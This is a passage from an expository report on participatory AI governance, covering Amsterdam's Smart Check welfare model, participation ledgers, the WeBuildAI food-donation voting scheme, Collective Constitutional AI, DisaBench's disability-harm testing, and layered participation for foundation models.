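The easiest remedy is to tell participants at the outset what they can change. If Amsterdam's officials had already settled on a pilot in 2021, they could have told the council that it could influence the variables but not whether the project went ahead. Members could then have skipped the meetings and gone straight to the elected city council. Lina Goelzer, who wrote the city's account, has also written a guide to defining the "space for participation" in an AI project. Open Research Amsterdam lists the guide with the question of what impact participants can actually have. Stating the limits gives participants no extra power, but it makes it harder for an organisation to exaggerate their role afterwards.

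Paying participants addresses the other half of participation washing, the use of unpaid labour. Sloane and colleagues recommend asking people for consent, letting them opt out, and compensating those who contribute. Pay also widens the range of people who can afford to attend. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) examined documents from four participatory AI projects in urban planning and found that only one set out its terms of payment. Even well-paid participants may have no influence, and people who need the money may feel unable to refuse or criticise.

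Mushkani's main proposal is a Participation Ledger, a record that links each contribution to whatever it changed. Suppose people at a consultation notice that an image generator omits wheelchair-accessible paths from its pictures of a new square. Staff enter the complaint in the ledger, with the terms of consent and pay. Engineers enter their fix, link it to the complaint, and write a test (a set of prompts and a scoring guide) to rerun on every later version. If a new version fails, an authorised community steward can issue a "capability voucher" to pause the image generator until the engineers repair it. Contributors can earn credits when a test based on their complaint catches a fault.

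The repeatable test is the best part of this, because it protects a concession after the people who won it are no longer involved. The rest depends on the organisation. A voucher works only if the organisation has agreed to honour it, in its own policy or in a contract, and the links record what the system's maintainers say they changed and why. Mushkani acknowledges that a ledger could help an organisation track its critics, or encourage it to fill in fields without sharing power. So far Mushkani has checked that sample entries fit the format, but reports no long-term use in a public service.

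A ledger would also handle amendments better than refusals. In Amsterdam, it would have linked the council's objection about age to the removal of that variable, and listed the advice to stop with no corresponding change. An auditor could have noticed this and asked for an explanation, but the project would have continued.

The remaining option is a right to refuse, which can belong to individuals or to a group. NIST suggests opt-out mechanisms, which suit individuals. An applicant in Amsterdam might have asked for a caseworker to do the screening instead, but would then have faced the caseworkers' biases and might have worried that opting out looked suspicious. A collective veto would have ended Smart Check in March 2022, before it scored any live applications.

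A veto raises the question of whom the council represented. It had at most 15 members, some of them advocates rather than recipients, while around 35,000 people in the city were on welfare by the end of 2024. Some recipients might have welcomed a model that promised fewer needless investigations. Representation matters a great deal when participants can block a project on other people's behalf, but less when they give advice, because an argument that age is a discriminatory risk factor is just as strong or weak whoever makes it. Choosing members by lot or letting recipients elect them would help, though neither would give taxpayers or future applicants a voice.

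Elected bodies have a better claim to decide for everyone, and Birhane and colleagues list among their concerns the use of participation as a substitute for democratic government. In Amsterdam, however, the elected councillors had little say either. They learned of the pilot only in March 2023, after years of development and in the month officials had set for its start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that the city council was "being informed" rather than asked. The Participation Council had also complained about the lack of democratic control.

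A refusal by participants could trigger a vote by elected officials. If the Participation Council's advice had obliged the elected council to decide in 2022 whether to proceed, councillors could still have overruled it, but only in public and with reasons. Private companies have no elected body to refer such a dispute to. The Scandinavian workers whose projects gave rise to participatory design had unions that could bargain with employers over new technology, but job applicants screened by a company's software usually have nothing comparable.

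## How people's input becomes design choices and tests

Even when participants have real authority, someone has to convert what they say into the weights, thresholds and training examples that software uses. Whoever does this makes decisions that participants may never see. The conversion is easiest to follow in a small system with a single task.

### Voting on food deliveries

Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, drive surplus food from shops, caterers and other donors to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. The charity's dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation by hand, and on a busy day one dispatcher might handle more than 100. They often did what was convenient, and a fifth of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, but its staff were unsure how to weigh a recipient's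 need against the length of the drive.

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, put this question to 23 participants over the course of a year, paying them $10 an hour. Three were staff, eight worked for recipient organisations, six were volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six worked for donors. The researchers first chose eight factors that people had often mentioned in earlier interviews, such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since a recipient's last donation. Each participant then built a model of how donations should be allocated:

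1. The participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients and chose which of each pair should get the donation. A program found the weights that best reproduced those choices. If a recipient's factors are *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, its score is *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …, where each *β* is the importance of that factor to that participant.
2. The participant wrote a scoring rule by hand, giving points for a short drive, say, or a high poverty rate.
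3. The participant saw how well the two models predicted their answers to 50 new pairs, and chose one to represent them.

Of the 15 people who completed all the sessions, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. One man thought policy should follow from principles, so he kept his rule even though it predicted only 76% of his answers, compared with 90% for the learned model. The other eight participants dropped out early, but their learned models stayed in the final algorithm.

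How the question was asked affected the answer. One member of staff favoured poorer areas when she wrote her rule, but gave more weight to travel time when she compared pairs of options, because comparing them made her think about day-to-day operations. She chose the model learned from her comparisons. Neither answer is obviously her real opinion, and a team that used only one method would have missed the difference.

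For each new donation, the program ranks the possible recipients according to every participant's model and combines the rankings with a method called the Borda count. A voter's last choice gets no points, the next one up gets one point, and so on. Here is an example with three voters and three options:

| Voter and ranking | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: X, Y, Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B: Y, Z, X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
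| C: Y, X, Z | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Total if A's vote counts four times | 9 | 8 | 1 |

Y wins easily when every vote counts equally. If A's vote counts three times, X and Y tie on 7 points. If it counts four times, X wins 9 to 8, although nobody's preferences have changed. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide the outcome.

In Pittsburgh the participants set the groups' voting weights. All but one thought the weights should differ, and the average of their proposals gave staff 46% of the vote, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Lee and colleagues divided each group's share equally among its members, so each of the three staff had about five times the weight of each recipient representative. The participants sensibly favoured the staff because they knew the whole operation, but this gave nearly half the vote to three employees of the organisation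 that already made the decisions.

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made:

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, from 0 for equal shares to 100 for one recipient getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per recipient organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Median poverty rate where donations went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
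| Median delivery distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, lower than either, so donations could be spread more evenly without anyone's input. The participants' input steered food towards poorer areas. The comparison was a simulation that included only some of the constraints dispatchers face, and the charity had not started using the algorithm when the paper appeared. The people who eat the food had no part in the design. Staff of the recipient organisations represented them, partly because 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for clients.

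Building the models had effects apart from the vote. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but found that volunteers' priorities varied widely. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight the staff gave to poverty and food access.

### Writing principles for a chatbot

Lee and colleagues could give participants such direct control because their algorithm had eight inputs with plain meanings. A language model has billions of numerical weights that no member of the public could set by hand, so people's input has to enter through training.

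*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project. The experiment used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model chooses between pairs of responses according to a set of written principles, called a constitution, and developers train on those choices. Developers normally write the principles, but in this experiment 1,002 American adults supplied them through Polis, an online tool where people vote on one another's statements and add their own. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

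The researchers made choices at every step. They matched the sample to the US population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, because the survey company didn't track it. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data. They wrote 21 examples to show participants what a useful statement looked like, and seven of these were inspired by Anthropic's existing principles. They then cut the submissions to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that this kind of training cannot meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

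The researchers selected statements using a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. A statement's score is the estimated share of the first group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the second, so a large group cannot simply outvote a small one. If 95% of one group and 40% of the other agree, the score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at about 0.72. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

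*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, objects that this process is "a kind of rule by the majority". That is a little unfair, since the scoring rule protects a group that votes differently from the rest, but only if the software identifies that group. Suppose 2% of each group are wheelchair users who all reject a statement that everyone else accepts. The statement would still score 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.96, as high as any in the experiment. An affected community may be a small minority like this, scattered across both groups. In this case, the majority did support a principle about being accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, so the public's constitution includes one, while Anthropic's had no specific focus on accessibility.

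Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on a standard one. The constitutions overlapped by about half and were the only difference between the models. The models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. Human raters found the two about equally helpful but slightly preferred the standard model for harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The public's model was also 2 to 3 points worse at reflecting Americans' political opinions, whatever their politics. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public wanted impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion.

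These differences are consistent with the two constitutions, but Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether a model follows its principles, so a participant whose statement made the final list could not find out whether it had any effect. *C3AI* (2025), a work on writing and evaluating constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows any particular principle.

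Later work has tried training AI on people's choices between examples instead of on general principles. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) reports a two-year project with 30 community organisations in Montréal. Participants supplied 634 concepts about what makes a public space inclusive, which the project reduced to six criteria. The project then collected 37,710 comparisons of paired computer-generated street scenes and used them to adjust an image generator. When residents compared the adjusted generator with the original, they preferred the adjusted one in 700 judgements and the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100.

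The adjusted generator therefore won 70% of the judgements in which people had a preference, but only a third of all judgements. Mushkani treats the neutral answers as a sign that the values at stake need discussion, rather than the generator needing further tuning. These answers could also mean that the two pictures looked much the same.

### Who decides what counts as a failure

People can also test a system, and their influence then depends on whether they apply a standard or set it. An agency might give parents a definition of offensive language and ask them to mark any letters that contain it. Their labels may be accurate, but somebody else has decided what to look for. If parents write the definition, they might fault a polite letter for listing every time the family asked for help. Consulting communities under NIST's Measure 1.3 could take either form.

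*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a Microsoft project, involved disabled people in defining the harms that AI models should be tested for. More than 100 of them joined five online workshops, and some also worked with specialists in red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail. Together they produced 12 categories of harm, including pity, stereotyping and advice to hide a disability. A category stayed on the list only if the testers could observe it in models' outputs and the people it would affect considered it meaningful. Disabled contributors could therefore effectively veto a category, but they could not keep one that the testers had failed to observe.

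The team then wrote 175 prompts and ran them through three language models. Two of the four annotators, all disabled people with expertise in red teaming, accessibility or inclusive design, judged each of the 525 responses. Questions with no hostile intent produced a harmful response about one time in seven. For example, a blind person who asked how to cook an egg might be told to touch the hot pan to check whether the egg was done. Stereotyping made up 42% of the responses that both annotators considered harmful. According to Kim and colleagues, software that detects toxic language does not flag these kinds of harm.

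The egg example is convincing because the response contains no rude words but could still burn someone. The study is weaker evidence that affected people notice what experts miss, because its annotators were both affected people and experts, and we can't tell what they knew from living with a disability and what they had learned at work. Kim and colleagues also recruited the workshop participants through a disability network for employees, which would not reach disabled people who are out of work.

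The annotators disagreed about 143 responses, more than a quarter of the total. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.31 and was only 0.09 for pity. A fifth rater with red-teaming expertise settled the disputes, judging 57 responses harmful and 86 safe, which raised the overall rate of harm from 17.5% to 23.6%. So one tester decided the hardest cases, although disabled contributors had a veto over the categories. Kim and colleagues publish both rates, which at least lets readers see how much that tester's decisions changed the result.

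A different set of annotators might have produced different results. When rating the prompts, each annotator gave the highest scores to categories close to their own experience. The annotators' disabilities involved mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision, so it is hard to know how a Deaf annotator would have judged the responses about hearing and speech.

Ordinary users can find faults too. *WeAudit* (2025), a study of tools for audits by users, cites earlier research in which users found harmful biases in image generators that expert auditors had missed. But the work can be unpleasant. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people tried to make a language model produce stereotypes about their own group, often drawing on discrimination they had experienced. Afterwards they were more distressed and more conscious of stigma,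 and they thought less of their own group. Kim and colleagues limited sessions to 90 minutes and let annotators skip categories that upset them. These seem like the minimum protections an organiser should provide.

### From a concern to a measurement

Testing a model's responses mainly protects the people who use it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that most publicly reported incidents harmed people who had not chosen to interact with the system. Job applicants and families in child welfare cases are in that position. To find harms to them, evaluators have to study how an organisation uses the system as well as what the system produces.

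Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose a process called context specification. A team asks people in a particular workplace what matters to them and turns their answers into "constructs", defined properties that an evaluator can observe. The team then works out how the system could produce each outcome and what evidence would reveal it. It records all this in a Context Brief, along with whatever remains uncertain.

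In one example, a hypothetical rail operator wants software to rank applicants for a safety-critical job. Someone asks whether employees are relying on the tool too much, and the team calls this construct over-reliance. A likely mechanism is that busy recruiters accept the top-ranked candidates by default. The evidence would include how often recruiters override the ranking and whether they read the software's summary before the application. Testing the software alone could not provide this evidence, so the evaluator has to watch recruiters at work.

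The example represents applicants less well. Holmes and colleagues list them among the affected groups, but the interviews are with recruiters, hiring managers and senior leaders, and the stakeholders in the sample brief are all on the employer's side. The ACLU criticised NIST's draft for much the same omission. An applicant might have asked whether the software penalises people who took time off to care for a relative. Once someone had raised that concern, an evaluator could test it by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the employment gap. Holmes and colleagues suggest that a language model could stand in for stakeholders where direct engagement is difficult, though they accept that unwritten knowledge usually has to come from people.

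Some objections also don't turn into measurements. The Amsterdam council, for example, complained that Smart Check's use of personal data was disproportionate. A Context Brief could still list such an objection beside the decision on whether to proceed, where leaders would have to answer it. Nobody yet knows how well this works under real deadlines and budgets, and Holmes and colleagues call for trials in actual deployments.

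### One model, many communities

Context specification begins with a known workplace, which the developer of a general-purpose model does not have. Other organisations may use the model to summarise job applications, answer patients' questions or detect fraud, so the developer cannot foresee every use and has no single affected community to invite.

*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) argues that foundation models have a "participatory ceiling." Participation works best when people discuss a situation they know. A teacher can judge the risks of a tutoring tool in her own classroom much better than whether respectfulness generally matters more than clarity. The companies that control the models also have little incentive to share decisions with outsiders. The paper makes both criticisms of Collective Constitutional AI, whose participants voted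 on abstract principles but had no say over the model's other training data or where it would be used. It also notes that the selection process dropped the more controversial statements, which arguably most need public discussion.

They would therefore put most participation at two further layers, built on top of the general model. One of their examples, also hypothetical, is software that transcribes and summarises medical appointments:

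| Layer | What it contains | What participants could do |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The general model | Raise demands with its developer, mainly through organisations at the next layer |
| Subfloor | Shared data, tests and rules for one field, such as healthcare | Patient groups pool recordings of different accents and dialects, and choose which risks to audit |
| Surface | One application in one place, such as a clinic | Local patients and staff decide whether they want the tool, and adapt it if they do |

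This arrangement helps small clinics because they do not each have to collect recordings of every dialect. Organisations at the middle layer may also have bargaining power that individuals lack. In another example, a journalists' union negotiates payment for the articles that developers use as training data.

Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, largely agree with Suresh and colleagues about where participation is practical, but note that they do not provide a full design process. Elmqvist and Hoggan's group comes from the Scandinavian tradition of participatory design. They focus on systems built on top of general models because they think training a general model is too expensive and too large a task for any community. They also cite a project in which contributors without formal training helped build machine translation for more than 30 African languages, so participation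 can extend well beyond one town or clinic.

Suresh and colleagues acknowledge problems that their proposal leaves unsolved. Adding layers makes it harder to say who is responsible. If the software misreports a patient's symptoms, the clinic can blame the shared speech model, whose maintainers can blame the general model underneath. An adapted model also inherits the biases of the one it is built on, and the patient groups would depend on the developer to correct them. Somebody has to decide where each field begins and ends, and who speaks for the people in it. A middle-layer body with a very wide remit could become as remote as the company it was meant to balance. Much of this time-consuming work would fall to people who already have too little time.

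The proposal also assumes that someone builds an application between the general model and the people it affects. A caseworker who pastes a family's file into an ordinary chatbot skips the upper two layers. The parents cannot object to a tool the agency never formally adopted, and they may not know the caseworker used it.
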